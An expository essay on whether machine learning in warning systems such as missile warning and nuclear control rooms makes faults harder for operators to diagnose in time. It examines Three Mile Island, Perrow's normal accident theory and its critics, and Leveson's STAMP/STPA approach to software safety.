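# Tight coupling and human diagnosis of faults in warning systems that use machine learning

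## Warning systems, machine learning and the time to decide

A warning system is a combination of sensors, software and people that reports a danger early enough for someone to act on it. Air-defence radars, missile-warning satellites, bedside patient monitors and the alarm panels of power plants are examples. Each leaves its users a decision window, the time between the first warning and the last moment a decision can take effect. The window may last hours in a nuclear power plant and seconds on a ship under missile attack.

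Programmers used to write the rules in warning systems by hand. Developers are now adding machine learning, in which engineers fit a mathematical model to examples and use it to classify new data. This could make warnings earlier and more accurate, but it could also create faults that operators cannot identify before they must decide. Some accident theorists would expect such faults wherever a system combines tight coupling (too little slack between parts for anyone to step in) with interactive complexity (parts that affect one another in unplanned or invisible ways).

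### One signal, from sensor to action

Missile warning is a good worked example because the United States has released some of its procedures. If a missile lifts off in Russia, an American infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume about one minute later, during a boost phase of four to seven minutes, according to a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The satellite immediately sends its data to warning teams at several headquarters, including NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

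A sensor produces only measurements, in this case the brightness of points in an infrared image. Detection is the step that picks out a possible event from the background. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined the rules that US Strategic Command issued for this work in 2011. The rules list aurora, solar glare and interference as the noise from which a launch must be distinguished. Newer rules may have replaced them, though Hayes judges that the basic design still holds.

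Tracking joins successive detections into a path, which gives the object's speed and heading. Classification assigns the object to a type, such as a short-range missile, an intercontinental missile or a space launch. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate or picture. The American system uses both infrared satellites and ground radars to detect the same missile, a practice its operators call dual phenomenology. The two types of sensor rely on different physics, so sunlight that looks like a missile plume in an infrared image should not appear on radar.

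A person has to judge the result when it reaches a display. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of a missile-warning officer, describes tracks filling the screens while the crew's timelines shrink from minutes to seconds. In October 2024 that officer's team tracked and reported nearly 200 missiles in an Iranian attack. Under the 2011 rules, a central Missile Warning Center decides whether an event in a regional theatre is real, then uses a voice conference to tell the commands at risk. An operator on the regional system must take two separate actions to release a warning message in peacetime, but a site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis. Commanders then send troops to shelter or fire interceptors, and in a nuclear attack the president decides whether to retaliate.

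Each stage simplifies the data before passing it on, so the operator sees a labelled symbol instead of the points of light the sensor recorded. If the symbol is wrong, the sensor may have picked up glare, the tracker may have joined two objects into one, the classifier may have assigned the wrong type, or the fusion software may have counted one missile twice. Strategic Command anticipated some of these errors and had names for reporting one missile under two track numbers and for reporting the wrong type of missile. It also told crews to shut down their outgoing message links, if necessary, when a system fault kept producing false reports. A crew can follow that order only after recognising that the system is at fault.

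### False alarms and missed events

A false alarm is a warning given when there is no real danger, and a missed event is a real danger that produces no warning. Strategic Command used narrower definitions for its crews. A false report was a released report of an event that had not happened or did not meet the written criteria for release. If an event met the criteria but no operator released a report of it, that counted as a mission failure.

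Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, so designers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. According to a teaching page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms, and which error matters more depends on the use. For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, Hayes reports, American commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because the missiles arrive so soon. For an attack on the United States, the same satellites feed a separate system whose warnings must be unambiguous.

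The trade is harder when the event to be detected is rare. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, mentions a mailbox in which only 0.01% of messages are spam. If a filter caught all the spam and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, then out of 10,000 messages it would flag one piece of spam and about 100 legitimate messages. Missile attacks are far rarer than spam, so even an accurate detector can leave its operators with mostly false alarms to sort.

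### Learned classifiers and confidence scores

A conventional radar detector applies a test designed by an engineer, who works out what echoes to expect from sea, land or weather, called clutter. The detector then classifies each patch of the radar picture as either target or clutter. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) contrasts this with a neural network, which can also sort the targets into classes. Engineers build the network by collecting echoes whose source they know, labelling them, and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, without specifying what a target looks like. The method depends heavily on the labels, because a large network can memorise the wrong ones along with the right ones.

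Aviation has already adopted machine learning in one warning system. According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, engineers designed the older cockpit collision-warning system, TCAS, around scenarios. Its successor, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models that developers produced with machine learning. The usual methods of showing that an aircraft system is safe assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and the FAA concedes that such explanations do not extend readily to AI. The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters to operators because their experience with a system remains useful while the system stays fixed but may mislead them if it changes.

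The difference between hand-written rules and machine learning probably matters more while operators are training than during an alarm, because an operator with four minutes to decide will read neither source code nor the numbers inside a network. A designer who can explain the rules can also tell operators which conditions produce false alarms, and instructors can rehearse those conditions with them.

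A learned classifier usually attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to its output. The score looks like a probability, but Google cautions that "[t]he probability score is not reality". In Google's example, two emails have scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the higher-scoring one.

Operators can read a score as a probability only if the model is calibrated, which *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) defines informally as confidence that corresponds to the observed frequency of being correct. If a calibrated classifier labels 100 tracks as missiles with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of them should be missiles. Testers check this by sorting n past cases into M bins according to their scores, then comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human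 Actions?* (2025) describes a common summary, the expected calibration error, which is a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M

Here |Bₘ| is the number of cases in bin m. A bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a gap of 0.2, and the model is overconfident there.

Even a perfect result would describe many past cases, and the operator has one case on the screen. The match can also break down after a distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared ways of estimating a radar detector's error rate in changing conditions without knowing the right answers, which is roughly the position of a crew on watch. Every method's estimates got worse as the number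 of target classes rose from two to five, though two new methods beat the older ones at each step. With more classes, a single confidence statistic also became a less useful sign of falling performance.

### Noticing, identifying and acting

Noticing that something is wrong, identifying its cause and choosing a safe action are separate tasks, though discussions of alarms often treat them as one. When the oxygen alarm on a bedside monitor sounds, the nurse has noticed a problem, but its cause may be a patient who is not breathing properly or a sensor that has slipped off a finger. Going to the bed to look is the right action in either case, so the nurse can do it before knowing the cause.

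Diagnosability is how likely an operator is to identify, within the decision window, what is producing a warning or what has gone wrong in the system. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured something close to this in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, analysing how licensed crews handled emergencies in full-scale simulators of digital nuclear control rooms. They counted a diagnosis error whenever a crew failed to decide correctly on the required action within the available time. This measure is broader than diagnosability because it includes planning the response. A crew could also avoid an error by choosing the right action for the wrong reason.

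The clock explained surprisingly little:

| Time available | Crews that failed, by event |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 of 7 in one event, 0 of 7 in another |
| 32 minutes | 7 of 10 in one event, 0 of 10 in another |
| 100 minutes | 9 of 9 in one event, 0 of 7 in another |

The groups were small, and the events came from different scenarios and two simulators, so the results don't support a general failure rate. They are, however, evidence against assuming that extra time is enough to prevent failures. Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve relating available time to the probability of failure under standard conditions, and it gives both four-minute events a probability of about 10%. Something other than available time, perhaps how clearly the instruments indicated the cause, must explain why one event had no failures and the other had seven.

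After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, regulators found a way to avoid part of the problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task HF4* project called for procedures that let operators control an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. Under these procedures, crews respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure or rising temperature, to keep the plant safe whatever the cause.

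That works where one action is safe under every likely explanation. Sending troops to shelter comes close, because it does them little harm if the alarm is false. Diagnosability matters most where the right action depends on the cause, as with nuclear retaliation. Waiting may lose the chance to respond to a real attack, but responding to a false warning starts a war.

### What the Pentagon is asking for

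American missile warning already uses machine learning. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new software from its FORGE programme for processing satellite data at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. SciTec (2025), which developed it, advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said the software detects more and stealthier threats sooner. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, confirmed the acceptance and reported faster threat detection, but did not mention machine learning. Neither published a false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the greater sensitivity SciTec claims comes with more false alarms.

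A year later, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, made a more ambitious request. It gave companies until 24 September 2026 to offer designs for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, map data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) links the demand to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where overworked operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors.

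DIU wants results on the display within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The normal load would be 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. The software should uncover patterns and relationships "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". It must also provide transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where each piece of information came from (data provenance). One set of outputs would go to operators as visual displays, and another directly to automated command-and-control systems. DIU leaves the human role open, with options ranging from an analyst who helps handle each alert, to a person who supervises and can intervene, to fully automated workflows.

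Some of these requirements conflict. The five-second limit applies only to the software, so an operator needs more time to read the reasoning and trace the sources. Nobody can redo by hand an analysis that exceeds human ability, so an operator who doubts an alert would have to check its sources or find an independent sensor. If the alert also goes straight to a command system, that system may respond before the operator has opened the explanation. But a good provenance record could lead an operator to a bad sensor in seconds, while searching through separate screens might take all the time available. DIU's solicitation only lists what it wants, so it can't show which effect would be larger. It sets figures for speed and volume but none for how often operators must catch a wrong output.

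Researchers could settle whether machine learning helps operators diagnose faults in a warning system by measuring the share of faults, in service or in a simulator, whose cause operators identify before they must decide, with and without the learned component. Machine learning might raise that share by detecting the danger earlier, which gives operators more time, or by pointing to the faulty part. It might also lower the share by adding faults that produce normal-looking output.

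The share of faults that operators diagnose in time should be considered together with the total number of faults. Suppose a learned component cuts the number of faults from 20 to 10, while the share that operators diagnose in time drops from 70% to 50%. The number they fail to diagnose in time still falls, from six to five, so the system may be safer even though its faults have become harder to diagnose. The remaining question is whether adding machine learning lowers or raises the share of faults that operators diagnose in time.

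## Normal accident theory and its critics

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known reason to expect faults that operators cannot diagnose in time. He argued that in some systems small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and that better training and equipment can make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out. Perrow wrote a paper for the commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, published a first version of the theory in 1981, and developed it in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999).

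### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

The plant's second reactor was running at 97% power when the pumps supplying water to its steam generators stopped at 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The steam generators could no longer carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the water circulating through it became hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the pumps stopped. So far the plant had responded as its designers intended. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, and it can melt if the water around it boils away.

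The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds. It stuck open, and water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed. According to Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the plant had installed the light as a safety improvement after the same valve failed once before.

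| Time since the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve fails to close | The light suggests that it has closed |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute | The crew sees a rising water level |
| 4½ minutes | Water is still escaping | An operator stops one emergency pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
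| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor starts turning to steam | The level rises further, which the crew reads as too much water |
| 8 minutes | Two closed valves are keeping backup water from the steam generators | An operator notices and opens them |
| 10 minutes | Escaped water collects under the reactor | An alarm reports it, but nobody connects it with the relief valve |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | Someone has closed a backup valve |

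The crew misjudged the water level in the reactor core because no gauge measured it. Operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water into that tank, so the tank's level rose while the reactor was losing water. Instructors had taught the operators not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. The crew therefore cut back the emergency water that would have protected the fuel.

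Other instruments pointed to the leak, but each reading had another plausible explanation. One procedure treated a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe normally ran hot because of a small leak, so the crew attributed the reading to that and to leftover heat. The shift supervisor remembered about 230°F, while the recorded data reached 285°F. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the computer printout that might have let the crew sort them out fell up to an hour and a half behind. A technical superintendent who arrived after 45 minutes had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure.

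The exact time of the correct diagnosis is hard to establish. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the backup valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. If the second account is right, they stopped the leak before they understood it. They waited almost another hour before restoring the full flow of emergency water, and the Commission judged that they overlooked the danger of an uncovered core for more than four hours. Some of the fuel rods had probably ruptured by about 6 a.m. The crew therefore had at most about two hours to save the fuel, and even the shortest estimate of the diagnosis time is longer than that.

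The crew found the closed feedwater valves much sooner, in eight minutes. Those valves had lights that showed their actual position, although a maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The difference suggests the quality of the information mattered at least as much as the time available.

### Complexity and coupling

In 1981 Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" interchangeably. His 1984 book separated them into two dimensions, which he summarised in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001).

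Interactive complexity is high when parts sit close together, share connections, feed back into one another and give operators only indirect information about their condition. In a linear system, the parts are separate and operators have direct information about them. A chemical plant is complex partly because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a problem in one stage can appear in the other.

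Coupling is tight when the process cannot wait, the steps must follow a fixed order, only one method works, and any buffers or substitutes are ones that designers provided in advance. In a loosely coupled system people can delay, reorder or improvise. Perrow's chart crosses the two dimensions:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
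| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can usually see what has happened but may be unable to stop the failure from spreading. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A stoppage on an assembly line is easy to understand and leaves time for repair. The nuclear plant's quadrant is the only one where operators face a fault that they can neither understand nor contain. Perrow also put military early warning in that quadrant.

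In a warning system, complexity makes faults harder to diagnose, and tight coupling leaves less time to diagnose them. Operators may be able to manage either one alone. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, each of which the crew could easily have handled separately.

### Who should decide, and whether safety devices help

Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need central control and local discretion at the same time. They need central control because tight coupling makes events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity also produces odd combinations of small failures, and the operators nearest the fault need discretion because they are best placed to make sense of them. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to provide both.

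The instructions for the emergency pumps show why it is hard to decide centrally what operators should do. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the flow because they had learned to avoid filling the pressurizer. After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, told plants to keep the pumps running. Perrow reports that this advice proved dangerous when another plant followed it a few months later, and that the company moved back towards the older instructions. The right action depended on the kind of leak, which the crew might not know when they had to act. Regulators later preferred symptom-based procedures, which were meant to let crews act without first identifying the leak.

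Perrow was also sceptical of adding safety devices, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with others. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so adding one part to a system of 20 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 210. In most pairs, the parts will never affect each other, but designers have to establish that. Princeton University Press's description of the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

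Perrow found smaller examples at Three Mile Island. The plant had a backup route for cooling water, but a supervisor did not trust its seals and vented radioactive gas instead. A Babcock & Wilcox official hesitated to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core because it would create other problems. These cases show that safety devices can add hazards, but showing that the devices do more harm than good would require a count of the accidents they prevented. Perrow accepted that safety systems help prevent accidents.

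### What "normal" and "inevitable" mean

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) calls an accident "normal" if the possibility of it comes with the system's design, even if it almost never happens. The word is "not a statement of frequency", and Perrow does not claim that normal accidents account for most accidents in complex systems. Nor does he expect each one to be a catastrophe. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984, but only the Bhopal plant did. According to Perrow, a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a crowd nearby and no warning.

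"Inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Suppose that a reactor has one chance in 1,000 of a system accident each year, and that the chance never changes. The probability of at least one accident in n reactor-years is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is about 33% after 400 reactor-years and 98% after 4,000. Given enough time, any hazard with a constant chance above zero becomes almost certain, and that is as true of dams as of reactors. The distinctive part of Perrow's claim is that operators and designers cannot reduce the chance to zero by trying harder, because they cannot prepare for combinations they have not imagined. They would have to change the system itself, by simplifying it or giving it more slack, or else abandon it.

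Perrow has sometimes made claims about how often normal accidents happen. In his 1981 article he called them "infrequent, but far from rare", but in his 2001 entry he called them rare. In 1981 he also forecast about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, a period he equated with 400 years of reactor operation. The forecast is testable in form, but Perrow did not define a near accident, so a critic and a supporter could reach different counts for the same five years.

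### The high reliability reply

In 1984, the year Perrow's book appeared, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Political scientist Todd La Porte, psychologist Karlene Roberts and physicist Gene Rochlin came to call these high reliability organisations, and looked to culture, training and flexible authority to explain their low accident rates. Their cases included air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

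*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes observations aboard aircraft carriers in port and at sea. The Navy replaced almost the whole crew about every 40 months, and many sailors were young and inexperienced. But the crews trained constantly, and they had an unusual answer to Perrow's conflict over authority. Although the ship was formally a steep hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, and would not be punished for a mistaken call.

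The researchers' best figures are for arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft. Before each landing, crews must set four engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people may listen as others repeat the settings aloud. The USS *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, after about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced crew members recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years. The Navy did not record errors that someone caught in time, so nobody knows how often the cross-checks were needed.

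This is strong evidence that an organisation can suppress a known kind of error, but weaker evidence about diagnosis. The correct setting follows from the type of aircraft, so a listener can recognise a wrong one at once. Cross-checking would not have helped the crew at Three Mile Island if everyone had been checking the same misleading light.

The flight-deck rule also works under favourable conditions. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that junior sailors may act on their own only to stop a landing. At sea, with little other traffic, that is almost always safe, and the sailor doesn't have to know what is wrong. A missile-warning crew has no equivalent action when delay could be as dangerous as a false report.

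These organisations were also probably less tightly coupled than the comparison requires. Rochlin and colleagues describe units that normally work below capacity so that they can take over one another's tasks, which is a form of slack. The carriers they watched were on peacetime duty, when a commander could delay flights or send them elsewhere. Rochlin and colleagues also acknowledge that air traffic controllers deliberately stay well within their limits, with rules such as five miles between aircraft.

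Roberts (1990), in *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, examined aircraft carriers against the components of risk that Perrow had identified. However, the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and without a matching group of accident-prone ones it cannot tell which practices made the difference. Roberts later noted, in *Organizing for Reliability*, that the units the group studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations around them.

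Improvement over time is more persuasive, though only to a limited extent. According to figures quoted by Flight Safety Australia, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Accidents may be "inevitable" in some sense, but their number can clearly fall a great deal. However, the totals aren't adjusted for the number of flights, and the Navy also rebuilt its flight decks and introduced new landing systems after 1946, so the totals can't be used to separate the effect of culture from the effect of engineering.

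The two schools also differ over warnings. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe tell managers to attend to weak signals of trouble, advice summarised in the essay *High reliability organizations*. Perrow objects that weak signals are plentiful and usually mean nothing. Nuclear plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and people could identify the few that mattered only in hindsight. Scott Sagan, who later compared the two theories using near misses with American nuclear weapons, sided mostly with Perrow.

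### Hopkins's objections and Perrow's answers

Andrew Hopkins, a researcher at the Australian National University, argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. He added that attempts to expand the theory had instead replaced it, and that it offers little guidance for policy.

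Perrow largely concedes that there are few cases. His 2001 entry, which does not mention Hopkins, describes system accidents as rare and component-failure accidents as vastly more frequent. It does not count the space shuttle *Challenger*, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Bhopal or Chernobyl as system accidents. In each, Perrow says, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He explains such accidents by other factors, including pressure to keep production going and investigators who find it convenient to blame operators. The concession is reasonable, but it means most famous disasters are not evidence for the theory.

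Other readers have counted the same four disasters as evidence for Perrow's theory. *Normal Accidents* (2000), MIT Technology Review's review of the second edition, took them as a perfect confirmation of his warnings. Rochlin and colleagues had listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as meeting his criteria. This disagreement between Perrow and informed readers over the best-known cases supports Hopkins's point about definitions.

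Three Mile Island also fits the theory awkwardly. Perrow writes in his entry that nobody does anything seriously wrong in the purest kind of system accident. But he also writes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and the plant had taken three backup pumps out of service in violation of federal rules. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questioned the theory's founding example and contrasted Perrow's technological explanation with an alternative account of major accidents.

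There is a serious case that the Three Mile Island accident was preventable, because two sets of engineers had foreseen it. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. That reactor was at only about 9% power, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. Colleagues supported the proposal, but it was still unresolved when the Three Mile Island accident happened. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately described much the same sequence in a report that reached the regulator in 1977 and the manufacturer in 1978.

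Perrow described this history in detail. He replied that the memo had competed with other work that looked more urgent at the time, and that a warning helps only operators who realise they are in the accident it describes. The second point is stronger because it shifts the claim from what engineers could foresee to what a crew could recognise, and the record supports him on the crew. But it suggests a cheaper remedy than abandoning nuclear power, which is an indicator that shows whether the valve is open or closed.

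Hopkins can easily find a claim of Perrow's that may be wrong. Perrow thought it might be impossible to combine a hierarchy with local authority to stop work, but aircraft carriers do so. This weakens his general claim about authority, but it doesn't address the harder case in which no action is safe.

Sagan expanded normal accident theory to include the limits of human reasoning and the conflicting interests of groups inside an organisation. Perrow welcomed these as further reasons why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. Hopkins objected that such problems also occur in simple systems, so if they explain an accident, complexity and coupling may add nothing to the explanation.

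Perrow's policy proposals are at least concrete. He would make owners pay the full cost of accidents, move hazardous plants away from cities, and loosen the connections inside them, for instance by no longer storing spent nuclear fuel in pools on top of reactors. An engineer could have recommended the last change without the theory, but the theory gives a reason to look for such connections.

### What would count against the theory

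The Berkeley researchers presented air traffic control as a counterexample to the theory, a hazardous and tightly coupled system that rarely fails. Perrow replied that people had made it safer by reducing its complexity and coupling, using separation rules and narrow routes. That may well be true, and the five-mile separation rule supports it. But if analysts call a system loosely coupled because it has few accidents, no safe system can contradict the theory.

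In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' positions on the chart from a rough idea of their accident records, and gave air traffic control as an example. He proposed collecting data with more rigorous concepts and testing systems that the chart had left out. He later cited a study of the petroleum industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker as a successful attempt to measure complexity and coupling, and said that it supported the theory.

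Comparing accident totals would be unfair to Perrow. Leveson and colleagues observe that airliners have very few accidents and that nuclear weapons have never detonated by accident, while mining, which is low on Perrow's chart, has always been dangerous. Perrow would answer that mining accidents are mostly component failures, which his theory does not cover. A long record without system accidents is also weak evidence against his theory. At the risk used earlier, one in 1,000 per reactor-year, there is about a two-in-three chance that 400 reactor-years would pass without a system accident.

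In a fair test of the theory, engineers would rate each system's complexity and coupling from its design, without knowing its accident history. Other analysts, who did not know the ratings, would then decide which accidents came from unforeseen interactions. It would count against the theory if complex, tightly coupled systems had no more of these accidents than other systems with similar hazards and the same amount of operation. It would also count against the theory if training alone, without a change in design, lowered their rate of these accidents to that of linear systems. Air traffic control could provide another test if someone measured its coupling and accident rate before and after the rules changed.

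Many computers failed to handle the date change at the start of 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He then suggested that normal accident theory suits single, hard-wired systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than loose networks of them. This shows a willingness to learn from evidence, but it also excludes cases that might have counted against the theory.

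The claim about diagnosis is easier to test than the claim about inevitability, because researchers can test it in a simulator without waiting for an accident. They could give crews two faults separately and then together. If crews identify each fault in time in 90% of runs, they should identify both in about 81%, provided the faults do not affect each other's symptoms or compete for the crew's attention. Perrow's account of Three Mile Island implies a much lower figure when the faults interact. If crews still identified both in about 81% of runs across many combinations of interacting faults, the theory's main reason why operators would be baffled would no longer hold.

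## Does the theory hold for software?

Perrow based normal accident theory mostly on plants and vehicles, whose parts wear out and break. Software doesn't wear out. A program that gives a wrong answer today would have given the same answer on its first day in service with the same inputs and stored data, so its faults are faults of design. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson asks what it could mean for a design to fail.

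Running extra copies of a program doesn't help much either. A plant with two pumps can survive the loss of one because the second is unlikely to break at the same moment, but two computers running the same program on the same data will produce the same error at the same time, which is a common-cause failure.

Interactive complexity can easily be worse in software than in a plant. Pipes cost money and take up space, so a plant's designers have reasons to limit the connections between its parts. Programmers have few such reasons, so they can easily write software whose behaviour nobody can predict under all conditions. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility". Operators also cannot see the connections in software as they can see pipes. Two programs may affect each other through a shared clock or area of memory.

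Designers have more control over coupling. They can add a queue, which holds messages until the next program is ready for them, or a timeout, which stops one program from waiting forever for another. They can also isolate programs so that a crash in one does not damage the others. Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow gave whole industries a single position on his chart, even though engineers choose the coupling of each design. The objection is especially strong for software, where two programs that do the same job may be coupled quite differently.

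But slack in software has drawbacks. If a queue delays radar data by 30 seconds, it uses up an eighth of a four-minute decision window, and the operator may mistake old data for current data. Designers also have to decide what the system does when a timeout expires. A similar decision was easy for Swedish railway engineers, whose signalling system compared two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, but missile warning has no such safe default.

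### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow and the Berkeley researchers confused reliability with safety by assuming that accidents start with something failing.

Their main example is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. A magnetic sensor in each of the craft's three legs was supposed to detect touchdown and signal the onboard software to shut down the descent engines. The sensors probably gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 4.8 kilometres above the surface. Such noise was normal, but the programmers had no instruction to clear it before the software began checking for a landing. According to Spaceflight Now, the software shut down the engines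 about 130 feet up, and the lander hit the ground at roughly 50 miles an hour.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent back no data from its descent. The review board found the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but did not rule out other causes, such as damage to the heat shield, according to findings quoted in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

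If the reconstruction is right, the legs, sensors, engines and software all met their specifications during the flight. A spare computer with the same software would have shut down the engines too. However, the project's testing was flawed. Engineers had tested the complete lander, but SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* reports that a design error had left the touchdown sensors wrongly wired, so the test did not reveal the false signals. Nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring. One could also call the missing instruction a fault in the software's specification, which makes the accident look less unusual.

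Leveson also describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England that is closer to the problem of warnings. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. As instructed, its programmers had made it sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were if anything in the plant went wrong. One day, just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

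An operator who correctly diagnosed that alarm would have gone to look at the gearbox. The alarm was accurate, but the danger came from the computer's response to it.

Leveson uses Perrow's term "system accident" for both cases. The cases support Perrow's claim that parts of a system can interact in ways its designers didn't anticipate, but his definition also requires several failures, and there may have been none in these cases. To cover software, the theory therefore needs to include interactions that don't involve failures.

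### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative, called STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Engineers start with constraints on what the system may do, such as "the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground". An accident happens when the people and machines in control do not enforce a constraint, perhaps because a part broke or a controller's model of the situation was wrong. The lander's software enforced the wrong rule because its designers had treated a signal from the legs as proof of a landing.

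System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method built on this model. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. Next, they examine how each command could be unsafe, and finally they look for how that could happen.

Take an imaginary military base where a radar tracks incoming missiles. A small program sounds a siren whenever a missile's predicted impact point is within five kilometres, and stops it when there is no such track. The loss to prevent is the death of people caught in the open. STPA considers four ways in which the siren command could be unsafe:

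| Unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| The siren does not sound when people need it | The predicted impact point is slightly wrong and falls just outside the five-kilometre circle |
| The siren sounds when it should not | Friendly aircraft keep setting it off, and people learn to ignore it |
| The siren sounds too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program waits for another radar detection, leaving too little time to reach shelter |
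| The siren stops too soon or continues too long | The radar loses sight of the missile, and the siren stops while the missile is still coming |

The last row describes an accident in which no part is broken. The tracking program deletes a track after several seconds without a detection, as its specification requires. The siren program then finds no track and stops the siren, also as required, so the warning ends when the system loses sight of the object, even if the danger remains.

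The analysts could then add two constraints. The siren must continue until the predicted time of impact has passed or an operator cancels it, and the operator's display must show a lost track differently from an empty sky. The second constraint would make the fault easier to diagnose.

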